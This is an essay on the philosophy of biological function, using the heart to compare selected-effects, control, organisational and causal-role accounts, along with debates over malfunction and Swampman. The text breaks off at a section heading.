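# Proper function and dysfunction in biology: selection, control and the case of the heart

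## What it means to say that a heart is for pumping blood

In biology and medicine, the function of a part is what the part is for, as distinct from everything else it happens to do. Hearts are for pumping blood, and kidneys are for clearing waste out of it. Biologists make claims like these about organs, cells, genes and behaviour, and since the 1950s philosophers of science have argued about what makes them true. Part of the difficulty is that someone who says what the heart is for seems not only to describe what it does, but also to imply something about why animals have hearts and to hold each heart to a standard that it can fail. Philosophers call a part dysfunctional when it does not do what its function requires in conditions that call for it, so an empty stomach that digests nothing is not dysfunctional. The phrase "proper function" comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who defined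 it in 1984. On her account, which is one of several, a part's proper function depends on the history of the kind of thing the part is, whether or not this particular part can perform it.

The heart is the standard example in this debate, partly because nobody disputes its basic physiology. A small patch of pacemaker cells in the heart generates its beat, so a transplanted heart keeps beating even though the surgeon has cut its nerves. Nerves and hormones adjust how fast and how hard it beats.

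A beating heart circulates blood and also makes sounds, but only circulation is its function, so "function" cannot simply mean "effect". Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, recounts how the philosopher of science Carl Hempel used this example to pose the problem of what "function" means. Hempel suggested that circulation is a function because it supplies nutriment and removes waste, which are necessary for the "proper working of the organism", whereas the sounds do nothing necessary for it. This is a sensible start, but it relies on a standard of proper working, which is what needs to be explained.

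### Three demands on an account of function

*Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996, revised 2026) lists three things that philosophers would like an account of function to do. It should separate functions from side effects and lucky uses. It should give function claims some explanatory force, so that saying what hearts are for helps to explain why they exist or why they keep working. And it should allow a part to have a function that it fails to perform. Not everyone accepts all three, and the entry does not call them strict conditions, but most of the arguments in the field are about which accounts can meet them.

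Usefulness alone does not distinguish a function from a side effect. Noses are useful for holding up glasses, but no one seriously thinks that noses are for that. *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions* (Rubner, 2023) gives an example involving the heart. An irregular heartbeat can help a doctor diagnose an illness and so save the patient's life, but hearts are not for diagnosing illness. Rubner's explanation is that this benefit is accidental, whereas pumping contributes systematically to the body's upkeep. This seems right, but "systematically" needs to be defined, and the rival accounts define it in quite different ways.

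Early attempts to show how function claims explain ran into trouble. Hempel thought of an explanation as a deduction from general laws, and he tried to analyze function claims that way. Suppose that all normal vertebrates have circulating blood, that hearts circulate blood, and that Fido is a normal vertebrate. It does not follow that Fido has a heart, because something else might be circulating his blood. Adding the premise that only a heart could do this would make the inference valid, but that premise is false, because surgeons have kept animals and people alive with artificial pumps. Cummins gives his own left kidney as another example. Its function is to remove waste from his blood, but he could manage without it as long as the right one is healthy.

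Cummins thinks these failures come from a deeper mistake, which is to treat a thing's effect as an explanation of why the thing is there. The length of a building's shadow can be used to work out the building's height, but it does not explain why the building is that high. Circulation is likewise an effect of the heart, so it is hard to see how it could explain why the heart is there. The rod on a sundial is there because its maker wanted a shadow to tell the time by, but hearts have no maker with reasons. Cummins concludes that philosophers should stop using functions to explain why a part is there and use them to explain what the larger system can do.

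Many philosophers still require a heart's function to explain why the heart is there, and have looked for a causal loop that runs from what hearts do to there being hearts. Several of these attempts descend from Larry Wright's 1973 definition, on which a part is there because of what it does. The loop need not run backwards in time, because the pumping that explains a heart could be earlier pumping, either by hearts in the animal's ancestors or by this same heart yesterday, which kept its own muscle supplied with oxygen. The ancestors' pumping would explain why there are hearts at all, and yesterday's pumping would explain why this one is still going. Much of what follows depends on which explanation a philosopher has in mind.

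### Type, token and the heart that cannot pump

The hardest demand, the one about failure, requires a distinction between types and tokens. A type is a kind of part, such as the human heart, and a token is one instance of it, such as a particular patient's heart. When physiologists write that the heart pumps blood, they are writing about the type, and they do not withdraw the claim when they meet a patient whose heart has stopped. On the usual view, as Rubner describes it, functions belong primarily to types, and Fido's heart has the function of pumping because it is a token of the type "heart". It can therefore have that function without being able to pump.

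In the Middle Ages, *functio* meant the exercise of a public office, as Krohs (2023) points out in *Function*, and the biological sense developed from this in the sixteenth century. A mayor who neglects the town is a bad mayor, and people can complain about her only because she still holds the office. Similarly, a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. If it lost that function when it lost the ability to pump, it would no longer count as failing.

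People appoint mayors, and a town has a charter or at least a custom that sets out what mayors are to do, but nobody appointed the heart. A stopped heart's function cannot come from what the heart is doing, what it is able to do or how it benefits the patient, because it is doing nothing, can do nothing and brings no benefit. One response is to deny that such a heart has the function at all. On Cummins's approach, a function is something that a part is capable of doing in the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, a heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers lacks the function of circulating blood if it cannot circulate enough to sustain life. Cummins accepts this. Paul Davies and Arno Wouters argue, more broadly, that Millikan and others were wrong to treat malfunction as an important part of how biologists ascribe functions. They may well be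 right about an anatomist comparing the jaws of fish, but their claim is much harder to believe about a cardiologist.

An individual heart that cannot pump can get its function from its type only if it still belongs to that type, and people often sort parts by what they do. If "heart" just means "thing that pumps blood", then a heart that cannot pump is not a heart, and so not a defective heart either. Davies raises this objection to accounts that rest on natural selection. Rubner avoids it by sorting parts according to structure, following the biologists' practice that Ron Amundson and George Lauder described. The tests are what the tissue looks like under a microscope, how the part develops in the embryo, where it sits and what it connects to. No single test is enough. Heart tissue can occur in a tumour elsewhere in the body, but the tumour is not a heart, because it fails the other tests.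 A stopped heart in its usual place passes them, so it still counts as a heart.

Sorting by structure lets us count a stopped heart as a heart, but it gives us no standard for calling that heart worse rather than merely unusual. Some people are born with their organs arranged in mirror image, the heart pointing to the right, and many of these hearts work well. They differ from the typical heart in position, while the stopped heart differs in not pumping. Every account of function has to explain why only the failure to pump counts as a dysfunction.

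### What kind of "ought" is involved

When we say that a heart ought to pump, "ought" means much less than it does in a moral claim. Philosophers usually explain this sense with a distinction between two uses of "good" from a 1956 paper by Peter Geach. A thing may be good as an instance of a kind, or good without qualification. González de Prado and Saborido (2023), in *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection*, illustrate the first use with a footballer who is good as a goalkeeper, and the second with the statement that peace is good.

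In *Good and Evil*, Geach offers a test for telling predicative adjectives, such as "red", from attributive ones, such as "good". A red car is red and is a car, and two people could learn these facts separately and combine them. But nobody can learn that a distant object is good, learn from a friend that it is a car, and conclude that it is a good car. "Big" is also attributive, because a big flea is not a big animal. Geach also claims that "good" is always attributive, so that there is no such thing as being simply good.

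That stronger claim is open to doubt. In *Geach on 'Good'*, Pigden gives the example of a nuclear missile. A person can grant that it is an excellent missile and still think it an evil thing, without meaning that it falls short as a missile or as anything else. Pigden seems to have the stronger argument, but the debate about hearts does not depend on it, since both philosophers agree that things can be good of their kind, and a function claim requires only that. A healthy heart is good as a heart. It does not follow that the world is better for its beating, since its owner may be a murderer, or that anyone is obliged to keep it going. González de Prado and Saborido make the latter point by classing function claims as evaluations, which concern what is good or bad in some respect, rather than prescriptions, which concern what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

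This makes the "ought" much less mysterious and easier to explain in terms of ordinary causes, but it does not provide that explanation. Geach remarks that someone who does not know what hygrometers are for does not really know what "good hygrometer" means. Similarly, we have to know what hearts are for before we can say what a good heart is, so we cannot use the notion of a good heart to explain what it means for hearts to be for something. Some philosophers also doubt that any purely causal process could set even this modest kind of standard. González de Prado and Saborido mention this objection but are not persuaded by it, because they think little is at stake in calling something good of its kind.

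### Purpose in biology before and after Darwin

Aristotle held that a full explanation of anything includes what it is for, so he saw nothing special about asking this of a heart. He applied the same idea to an eye and to a falling stone, which he thought falls to reach its natural place. Explanation by purpose is called teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. Galen, a physician of the Roman empire, explained the organs by their usefulness to the whole body, and his approach dominated medicine until the seventeenth century. Physicists had given up purposes during the Renaissance and, as Krohs notes, their theories explained just as much without them.

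People who studied living things found the habit harder to break. William Harvey, who established the circulation of the blood, wrote of the heart's "function", and philosophers have often read him as saying what the heart is for. Krohs doubts this reading because Harvey treated the heart's "action" and its "function" as the same thing, and never gave the function as the reason the heart exists. Other scholars find much of Aristotle's thinking in Harvey's. The question still matters because critics of evolutionary accounts of function cite Harvey as someone who knew the heart's function more than two centuries before anyone knew about natural selection. If Harvey meant only that the heart pumps, his example is weaker evidence against those accounts than the critics think.

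By the early nineteenth century, the most influential explanation of purpose in nature was William Paley's argument that organs suit their tasks so well because a benevolent Creator designed them to. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection explained the same fit without a designer. If an organ's purpose had been the Creator's purpose, then biologists who no longer appealed to the Creator apparently had no basis for speaking of purposes. Some readers, including the biologist Michael Ghiselin, have credited Darwin with getting rid of teleology altogether. But Darwin himself kept using teleological language. He described the swim bladder of fish as an organ built for one purpose, flotation, that had become an organ for another, breathing.

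The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr later set out why talk of purpose made scientists uneasy. It seemed to bring in a special life-force and to let the future cause the past, as when someone explains a heart by the circulation that comes after it. Both would conflict with explanation by ordinary mechanisms. Talk of purpose also suggested a mind at work where there is none. Other writers have complained that claims about purpose are impossible to test. The behaviourist psychologists tried to do without purposes entirely and describe only regular links between stimulus and response. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh took a milder approach, coining the word "teleonomic" for goal-directed systems in the hope of describing them without the Aristotelian associations.

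Neither move got rid of functions. Krohs reports that biologists found the behaviourists' complete abstinence unconvincing and abandoned it. The reason seems to be that biologists need functions in their everyday work. A physiologist who wants to know how a body keeps its tissues supplied with oxygen has to pick out, from the many things the heart does, the one that matters to the supply. A doctor who calls a heart diseased is comparing it with a standard, and she could not tell that anything was wrong from a list of what that heart does. Krohs also observes that scientists often discover what a part was contributing through its breakdown.

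So the task for philosophers has been to keep the functions and find something in the natural world, with no designer and no life-force, that could set the standard. There are five main proposals:

- On the selected-effects account, which Millikan and Karen Neander developed, a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured parts of its type.
- On the control account of González de Prado and Saborido, a part gets a function from a system that regulates it, promoting some of its behaviour and counteracting the rest.
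- On the organisational account, a part's function is its contribution to keeping in existence the self-maintaining system that in turn maintains the part.
- On the causal-role account, which is Cummins's, a part's function is whatever it contributes to a capacity of the larger system under study.
- On the goal-contribution account, of which Christopher Boorse and Rubner hold versions, functions are regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction.

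## Function as what a part was selected for

On the selected-effects account, a heart ought to pump because earlier hearts pumped and their pumping helps explain why this heart exists. The account descends from Larry Wright's 1973 article. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, writes that Wright's article "decisively re-oriented" the debate and that much of the work since has refined his original idea, although some of the people doing that work would deny it.

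### Wright's two clauses

In Wright's definition, as given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Pumping blood meets both conditions, since hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping happens because hearts are there. The heart's sounds are also a consequence of its being there, but they are not its function, because they are not why animals have hearts.

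Cummins's objection to effects that explain their own causes does not apply if the first clause refers to the pumping of earlier hearts. A woman's heart pumps long enough for her to have children, who inherit what is needed to build a heart, and their hearts pump in turn.

Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) points out that Wright himself refused to treat "because it pumps" as short for "because things like it have pumped in the past". On his account, hearts are there now because of what they do now, and Millikan complains, with some justice, that he never explained how that could work.

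His "because" was also too broad. In the best known of Christopher Boorse's several counterexamples, a scientist notices that a hose in his laboratory is leaking chlorine, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there, so this use of "because" implies that releasing gas is the leak's function, which is obviously false.

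### Selection of a part and selection for an effect

Millikan, Neander and others replaced Wright's general "because" with a history of selection. Suppose that some distant ancestors inherited vessels that moved blood a little better than their neighbours' did, and that they left more offspring as a result. After many generations, most animals in the population have the better vessels, and they have them because those vessels moved blood. The leak in the hose has no such history, since it inherited nothing from earlier leaks and did not outcompete leaks that released less gas.

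An appeal to selection also lets us separate a function from the effects that accompany it. The philosopher Elliott Sober used the example of a child's toy in which balls of different sizes drop through finer and finer sieves. Only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. There has been selection of green balls but selection for smallness, since a small red ball would have got through and a large green one would not. Similarly, natural selection has favoured hearts that thump, but it favoured them for pumping, because moving blood kept animals alive and the noise made no difference. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) gives the example of zebra stripes. If some biologists are right that stripes spread because they kept biting flies away, then deterring flies is a function of stripes and entertaining safari guests is not.

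A part can have more than one function under this test. Hearts that pumped blood delivered oxygen by doing so, which is how pumping helped the organism. On this account, the heart has both functions.

### Millikan's proper function

Millikan's definition is wider than natural selection, because she wanted it to cover words, customs, learned behaviour and tools as well as organs. Roughly, an item can have F as its proper function in either of two ways. First, it may be a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that did F because of the features it copied, and exist partly because they did F. Hearts get their function this way. Second, an earlier device whose function was to get F done may have produced the item as its normal way of doing so. Millikan calls functions of this second kind "derived", and even something new can have one. For example, if an animal's brain has a learning system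 for adapting it to its surroundings, and the system forms a new pattern of connections between nerve cells, that pattern can have a derived function even though no ancestor had it.

Neander limited her account to biology. She defined a part's function as whatever parts of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the animal's ancestors and led natural selection to favour the genes for the part.

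Both philosophers settle what a heart is for by looking at its ancestry, and this is how a heart can have a function that it cannot perform. For a patient whose heart has stopped, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The hearts of the patient's ancestors circulated blood.
2. Animals whose hearts circulated blood well left more offspring than animals whose hearts did it badly.
3. The genes for building such hearts therefore spread and stayed common.
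4. The patient inherited copies of those genes, and this heart grew from them.
5. So this heart belongs to a line of hearts that exist because they circulated blood, and circulating blood is its function.

The first three steps are about other hearts, and the fourth is about how this one came to exist. None of them depends on what this heart can do today, so the conclusion remains true after it stops beating.

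Millikan thinks that accounts based on present abilities fail at this point. She asks what makes something a member of a category such as "heart", "can opener" or "mating display", which can include defective members. Resemblance to working can openers does not explain why a broken one counts as a can opener. Driftwood can look like an oar without being one, and an inventor might build a can opener on a completely new principle, so that it resembles no earlier can opener and also fails to open cans. The fact that most hearts pump also does not explain why the few that don't should be held to the same standard. In some categories, even the typical member fails. Most performances of a mating display may attract nobody, even though the display is for attracting a mate.

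Millikan's argument about background conditions is perhaps better. Everyone agrees that a part has to do its job only in normal conditions. Nobody calls a mouse defective because it fails to run from a cat while underwater. But it is hard to say what "normal" means. It can't mean average for the universe, which is mostly empty space close to absolute zero. If it means average for mice, then throwing every mouse but one into outer space would change what is normal for the one left behind. If it means the conditions that would suit mice best, it includes a world without cats. Millikan concludes that normal conditions have to be something like those in which the dispositions of mice's ancestors actually helped them to survive. For a heart, these would presumably include a supply of oxygen, so a heart that stops because its owner is drowning need not be defective. A rival could define normal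 conditions by this history and still base functions on present abilities, but that would concede a good deal to Millikan.

Critics of this view usually cite Harvey, who knew nothing of natural selection. Millikan agrees that selection is not part of what "function" means. Her definition is meant to be theoretical, like the definition of water as H2O, and people recognised water long before anyone knew what it was made of. Neander does analyse a concept, but she says the concept to analyse is the one used by the relevant scientists, here modern biologists, not Harvey.

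Neander's reply depends on how biologists talk, which is disputed. Garson notes that some philosophers reject the selection account because evolutionary biologists do not generally mention selection history when they say what a trait is for. He thinks the best argument for the account is that it meets the three usual demands on a theory of function, which seems a safer defence than Neander's.

### How far back to look

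The function of a part can change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible history of feathers, in which they first spread because they attracted mates, later helped to keep animals warm, and later still provided good surfaces for controlling flight. If selection at any time in the past were enough to give a part its function, feathers would keep every function they had ever had, and the useless eyes of a blind cave fish would still be for seeing.

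In 1994 Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that only recent selection should count, since it explains why a part is still around rather than how it first arose. On this "modern history" theory, the cave fish's eyes have lost their function, because seeing stopped helping fish of its kind leave more offspring long ago. Recent selection mostly removes harmful changes, as when a young animal with a badly malformed heart dies before it can breed, and usually creates nothing new. Critics still object that claims about functions are impossible to test, because nobody can say exactly when a part gains or loses a function. This objection is reasonable for parts whose use is changing, but it matters very little for the heart, because selection for pumping has presumably never stopped.

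Joshua Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that evolution is often too complicated for the account. A trait may help its owner while it is rare and harm its owner once it is common, as when predators learn to recognise a colour pattern that used to confuse them. This makes it hard to name one effect that explains why the trait is there. They accept that the account may work in simple cases, but think there are too few of these to be of much interest. Samir Okasha replied that the problem is less severe if these populations usually settle into a stable balance. Garson replied that a function can be a true part of the explanation without being all of it. The heart looks like one of the simple cases, since an animal needs a working heart however many of its neighbours have one. The account may therefore work for the heart, but that doesn't refute the claim that most traits are more complicated.

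### Davies's objection

Davies objects that if we sort parts by what they do, a heart that cannot pump is not a heart at all. This is potentially more damaging, because failure is what the account is supposed to handle best. The objection relies on a distinction between a trait in general and the variant of it that selection favoured. In the English peppered moth, for example, wing colour is the general trait, and dark wings are the variant that did well in woods blackened by soot, because birds could not see them easily. If "heart" means the favoured variant, an organ that has never been able to pump lacks the feature that selection favoured, so it does not count as a heart and has no function to fail at. If "heart" means hearts in general, the organ does count, but then success in some hearts seems to give functions to all the others. By that reasoning, the pale wings of a moth in a sooty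 wood would have the function of hiding it against soot.

The objection is much weaker for a heart that worked for sixty years and then failed, because when it formed, that heart had the feature that selection favoured. Davies must also assume that a part stops belonging to its kind as soon as it loses the ability, and a selection theorist has no reason to accept this. But hearts that were defective from birth are a real difficulty, and doctors see many of them.

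Ema Sullivan-Bissett replied to Davies in *Synthese* in 2017, adding a requirement about structure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To count as a heart, a part must have a suitable line of ancestors, which selection favoured for pumping, and its structure must fall within the range of reasonable departures from the way working hearts develop. Descent alone is too weak a test, because a person's lungs also come from ancestors who had hearts. The structural requirement also excludes a shapeless lump of tissue in the chest. In Holt-Oram syndrome, a rare condition, a mutation in the gene TBX5 often leaves a hole in the wall between two chambers of the heart. The rest of the heart forms in much the usual way, so it meets both requirements and counts as a defective heart.

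This seems to be a good reply, and it is close to Rubner's way of sorting parts, except that what a part is for still depends on its history. Its drawback is that it gives up Millikan's claim that the right history is enough to set the standard, since the right structure is now necessary too. It also leaves a vague boundary between a badly malformed heart and a lump, but any account that allows for defective hearts will have to draw that line somewhere.

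Selection theorists can also point out that selection works on averages. Genes for building hearts spread because most of the hearts they helped to build could pump, and those same genes are part of the reason the occasional failures exist. Successful pumping by earlier hearts therefore helps explain the existence of a heart that never worked as much as that of a healthy one, whereas the success of dark wings does not help explain the existence of a pale moth's wings.

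### Garson's extension to parts that merely last

Traditional versions of the account apply only to things that reproduce or get copied. Garson thinks there is no good reason for this restriction. He defines a function as an activity that contributed to a trait's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. "Differential retention" means that some things last longer or better than their rivals, whether or not they leave copies.

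His main example is the synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell signals to another. Synapses do not have offspring, but when two or more nerve cells connect to the same target, a more active connection may displace a less active one. In experiments from the 1960s, neuroscientists covered one eye of newborn kittens. Over the next few months, most cells in the kittens' visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye, and they did not recover when the patch came off. Kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept the ordinary proportion of cells that respond to either eye, so the researchers inferred that disuse alone did not explain the change and that the active connections had displaced the idle ones.

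Garson argues that carrying visual information explains why the surviving synapse is there, just as pumping explains why the heart is there, and that anyone who accepts functions from natural selection should also accept functions from the process that preserved the synapse. Philosophers had already extended the account to trial-and-error learning, where an animal repeats behaviour that was rewarded, and to the immune system, which multiplies whichever antibodies match an infection. Millikan could say that the synapse has a derived function, which it gets from the brain's general capacity to adapt. Garson accepts derived functions but thinks this is a roundabout way of reaching the same result.

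He is probably right that copying is not essential. The trouble is that many things outlast others. On a beach with hard and soft rocks, the waves wear away the soft ones first, and the hard ones remain because they are hard, but nobody thinks that hardness has a function in a rock. Small stars likewise outlast large ones. Tim Lewens discusses currents that sort pebbles by size along a shore, and he concludes that trying to separate genuine functions from these imitations is a "waste of time".

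Clay crystals pose a similar problem for the older versions, which require copying. The crystals can grow, break up and seed new crystals that repeat their irregularities, so some patterns become more common than others. Mark Bedau pointed out that this process has all the usual ingredients of natural selection, although clay crystals do not seem to have functions.

Garson's answer to all of these cases is that selection happens only within a population, and that similar things in one place form a population only if they affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Synapses compete with one another to survive, whereas a hard rock would have lasted just as long without the soft rock beside it. This answer works well for scattered rocks and stars. It is less convincing for clay, because crystals growing from the same water might well compete for the minerals in it.

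Neander found a problem with the condition. Suppose that the rocks lie in a heap and the waves grind them together, so that the hard ones wear down the soft ones and the rocks do affect one another's survival. Garson admits that this case is much trickier. He answers it with an idea from John Matthewson, that populations come in better and worse examples, and that in a good example each member affects many of the others. The heap is a poor example because a rock grinds mainly against those it touches. But the same might be true of synapses, which compete with others on the same target and not with every synapse in the brain. The condition therefore has to be strict enough to exclude the heap without excluding synapses, the case that Garson most wanted to include.

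The argument continues. Garson's *Functions and Populations* (2024) responds to several critics of the population condition and describes a population as individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. Dussault and Bouchard's *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology* (2025) considers whether the generalized theory could apply to ecosystems, and finds that it avoids some of the objections to applying the older theory there. González de Prado and Saborido treat a part's regulation by another system as a form of selection in its own right.

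### Parts with no history

Some parts seem to be useful before they have any history of selection. Presumably some animal was the first to have a light-sensitive patch of skin, and the patch may have helped it from the start. But none of its ancestors had such a patch, so on the selected-effects account the first patch has no function. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* attributes to Krohs the general complaint that Millikan's theory cannot give functions to new traits.

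A selection theorist can reply that the first patch was a lucky accident. It was there because of a copying error in the animal's genes, not because it was useful. Later, the animal's descendants have the patch because it was useful. On Millikan's rough wording, this could happen within a generation or so. The problem also arises only for new kinds of part. A mutation that strengthens the heart's muscle leaves the heart with its old function, which it now performs better. It is still a little strange that the patch in the first animal has no function while an identical patch in its great-grandchild does. But this is the right result if a function claim is supposed to explain why a part is there.

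The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a more extreme case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree near him in a swamp, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him that seems to carry on with his work. Millikan had described much the same accident in 1984. Swampman, as philosophers call the copy, has a heart that beats exactly as Davidson's did. But no earlier heart played any part in producing it, so on Millikan's account it is not for pumping blood, and his eyes are likewise not for seeing.

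Many people find this absurd. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, a paper defending Millikan's kind of approach to the mind, reports from an informal survey of like-minded colleagues that this case is the main thing stopping them from accepting the approach.

Millikan answers, in her own words "rather brazenly", that Swampman's heart is like fool's gold. People who know what "gold" means can still mistake fool's gold for the real thing, and a heart can likewise have all the marks of a purpose without having one. In the real world, she says, nothing remotely as complex and well organised as a human body has ever existed without the right sort of history. That makes such organisation an excellent sign of function, but function does not consist in organisation any more than acidity consists in turning litmus paper red. Since her definition is a theory of what functions actually are, she does not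 think that imaginary cases can refute it.

Millikan, in *On Swampkinds*, argues that the dispute over Swampman is about more than a word. Biologists can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog, because frogs inherit copies of genes from a common stock and selection keeps weeding out harmful changes. Nothing comparable connects Swampman with the human species. He resembles other people only because he resembles Davidson by coincidence. He belongs to no biological group against which he could be judged normal or abnormal, so his organs work neither properly nor improperly except relative to an observer's interests. If his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, she says, then making soup is as much its function as thinking.

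Suppose a valve in Swampman's heart tears a week after the lightning. A cardiologist could repair it with the usual operation, and would surely say that something had gone wrong with it. Millikan can allow this, relative to the cardiologist's interest in keeping him alive. But on this view, Swampman's survival has no more to do with what his heart is for than the cannibal's dinner has to do with what his brain is for. That seems wrong even if we accept everything Millikan says about species.

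Fred Dretske tried to make the result easier to accept by imagining a whirlwind that, by chance, assembles an exact copy of his Toyota. He expects us to agree that the copy's fuel gauge does not have the function of showing how much fuel is in the tank. That may be right, but we usually think a gauge gets its purpose from the people who make and use it. We don't think that about hearts, so the example may not persuade anyone who wasn't already convinced.

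By the end of that week, Swampman's heart also has a short history, since it is still alive partly because it pumped blood to its own muscle the day before. Neither Millikan nor Garson would count this as the right kind of history, Millikan because nothing has been copied and Garson because the heart has not outlasted any competing parts. On Garson's theory, Swampman's heart would never acquire a function, however long it kept him alive, although some of the synapses in his brain could acquire functions as they displaced others.

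## Function as what a part is controlled to do

On the control account, a part gets its function from whatever regulates it, regardless of its ancestry. So Swampman's heart has a function from its first beat, because his nerves and hormones already adjust it, just as Davidson's adjusted his. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder defended a view of this kind in 2004, and González de Prado and Saborido reached a similar one by a different argument in 2023.

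### Functions from design and functions from control

Schroeder (2004), in *Functions From Regulation*, begins with the stapler on his desk. If it has staples and still won't staple, something is wrong with it, because somebody designed it to staple paper.

Ordinary objects can also get functions they weren't designed for. In *Monsters Among Us*, Schroeder imagines moving a saltshaker and a peppershaker to show how a bicycle crash happened, with the saltshaker standing for a cyclist. While he is using it this way, the saltshaker ought to move as the cyclist did, and if his hand slips, it moves incorrectly. Once he puts it down and loses interest, there is no longer any way it ought to move.

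Schroeder thinks that natural selection, like design, fixes what a thing is for when it comes into being, and that the function then stays with it. A function that comes from control lasts only as long as the control, or the intention to control, does. So anyone who wants functions that don't depend on history should look for something in nature that acts on a part as the hand acts on the saltshaker. Schroeder looks to cybernetics, the study of systems that govern themselves by feedback. Another of his papers, *New norms for teleosemantics* (2004), presents feedback control as a source of natural standards parallel to natural selection but distinct from it.

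Schroeder was mainly interested in brains, and one of his reasons comes from experiments published around 1990. Neuroscientists surgically rerouted the optic nerve in infant ferrets to a part of the brain that normally relays sound. The animals' hearing cortex then developed much as visual cortex does, with a fairly regular map of the retina, and the ferrets behaved as if they could see, though not well. If natural selection settles what this cortex is for, it is for responding to sounds, however well it now responds to light, a conclusion Schroeder finds very hard to believe.

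Millikan's derived functions offer a possible answer, since the cortex might get the function of responding to light from an evolved mechanism that adapts the brain to its input. Schroeder replies that until modern medicine, individuals who needed such drastic reorganisation generally died without offspring, so selection never favoured the ability to reorganise in this way. Millikan could respond that selection favoured the same mechanism for smaller adjustments, so Schroeder's reply is not decisive. But the ferret case does show why someone might want a part's function to depend on what controls it now.

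The person moving the saltshaker intends it to move in a certain way, but nothing inside a ferret has intentions about the ferret's cortex. Schroeder acknowledges that the main problem is to find a natural counterpart of control that involves no intentions, and he says it is an open question whether the approach will succeed.

### From selection to regulation

González de Prado and Saborido do not rely on the analogy with everyday control. They argue instead that regulation is a kind of selection, so that people who already accept functions from natural selection should accept functions from regulation too. The argument runs as follows:

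1. If a selective process favours something because it produces a certain effect, then producing that effect is its purpose.
2. A selective process is one of differential reinforcement. It promotes, keeps or repeats items with some features, and inhibits or removes items with others.
3. A regulator promotes some of a part's behaviour and inhibits the rest.
4. So regulation is a selective process.
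5. So if a regulator favours a part's behaviour because of a certain effect, then producing that effect is the behaviour's purpose.

They assume the opening premise because they are addressing people who believe it, but they do explain why they think selection matters. They find Wright's causal loop insufficient, since a thing can exist because it has some effect without existing in order to have it. Selection adds a distinction between what the process favours and what it rejects, which already looks something like a standard.

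The definition of selection is more open to dispute. González de Prado and Saborido illustrate selection with a gardener who keeps the flowers and cuts the weeds. They want to explain where standards come from, so defining selection with words like "good", which already contain a standard, would make their argument circular. Defining it as reinforcement avoids this. Reinforcement means leaving more offspring in natural selection and lasting longer in Garson's synapses. They think a process might also reinforce something by activating it more strongly, or by using it more often than an alternative.

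They concede that some differential reinforcement is too simple to count as selection, and that there will be borderline cases. This weakens the argument a little, because it no longer follows from the definition alone that regulation is selection. The remaining argument, from resemblance, is quite good. Staff are selected by an employer and cattle by a breeder, but natural selection usually has no selector, only an environment in which some animals do better than others. A regulator is a distinct thing that acts on the part it regulates, so in this respect regulation is more like ordinary selection than natural selection is.

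On their definition, a trait has the purpose of producing some effect if a regulator reinforces the trait because it tends to produce that effect, or inhibits it because it tends not to. A trait fails when it behaves in ways that the regulator tends to counteract. "Tends" matters here because a regulator can act against a fault without correcting it, and if failure required successful correction, the worst faults would not count as failures.

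Purposes of this kind explain why a part keeps behaving as it does, but not how parts of its type became common. González de Prado and Saborido think this suits much biological research, since a physiologist often wants to know how a living animal works and isn't particularly interested in its ancestors. They don't reject evolutionary purposes, and they expect the two kinds of purpose to agree in most cases because natural selection produced most regulators.

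### What counts as a regulator

If you push a marble up the side of a bowl, it rolls back to the bottom. If a chemist adds more of the product to a reversible reaction at equilibrium, the reaction partly reverses and uses some of it up. Both systems resist disturbance, but nobody thinks the marble's purpose is to be at the bottom of the bowl. If resisting disturbance were enough for regulation, many systems like these would have purposes.

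González de Prado and Saborido therefore adopt a narrower notion of regulation from the philosopher Leonardo Bich and his colleagues. A regulator has to meet several conditions:

- It is a dedicated subsystem, distinct from the part that it adjusts.
- It is sensitive to the particular changes that it responds to, whether they occur inside the organism or outside.
- It works at its own rate, so that its activity is partly independent of the activity it adjusts. Bich's group calls this "dynamical decoupling".
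- The rest of the organism keeps it going.

Gravity and the slope of the bowl bring the marble back, and no separate part detects that it has moved. The beach rocks, and probably the clay crystals that are a problem for other selection theories, also lack a part that detects changes, so González de Prado and Saborido don't need Garson's condition about populations.

"Dedicated" could be a problem because it sounds like another word for "having a purpose". They say they mean only that the subsystem helps to cause the reinforcement. But the slope of the bowl also helps to cause the marble's return, so dedication in this sense excludes very little, and the other conditions have to exclude the marble.

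A regulator can change how fast a process runs or switch it into another mode. Some bacteria, for example, have a group of genes called the lac operon, which lets them switch from living on glucose to lactose. The more familiar picture of regulation is a thermostat, which holds a room at one temperature. Bechtel and Bich, in *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, argue that the physiologists Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon understood regulation broadly, and that the cyberneticists narrowed it to negative feedback. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (2025) describes the narrower picture as one of mechanisms that hold important variables at fixed values, called setpoints. The control account needs only a regulator that favours some behaviours over others, and it does not need setpoints.

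The conditions may still be too broad. When a growing tumour runs short of oxygen, it releases signals that make nearby blood vessels grow towards it. The tumour is distinct from the vessels and sensitive to oxygen, the patient's body keeps it alive, and it promotes one kind of growth over others. It seems to follow that the new vessels have the purpose of feeding the tumour, and that a vessel that stops short of it has failed.

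González de Prado and Saborido could answer that real regulation responds to threats to the organism, which is how they first introduce the idea. But then the standard would depend largely on survival, as it does on the organisational account, and they present their view as different from that account. They also allow that a regulator can give a bacterium a purpose that does it no good. So I suspect they would have to accept the tumour case and add that a purpose can be bad. That is consistent, but it makes the purposes that come from regulation look much less like the functions doctors care about.

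### Bacteria and blood sugar

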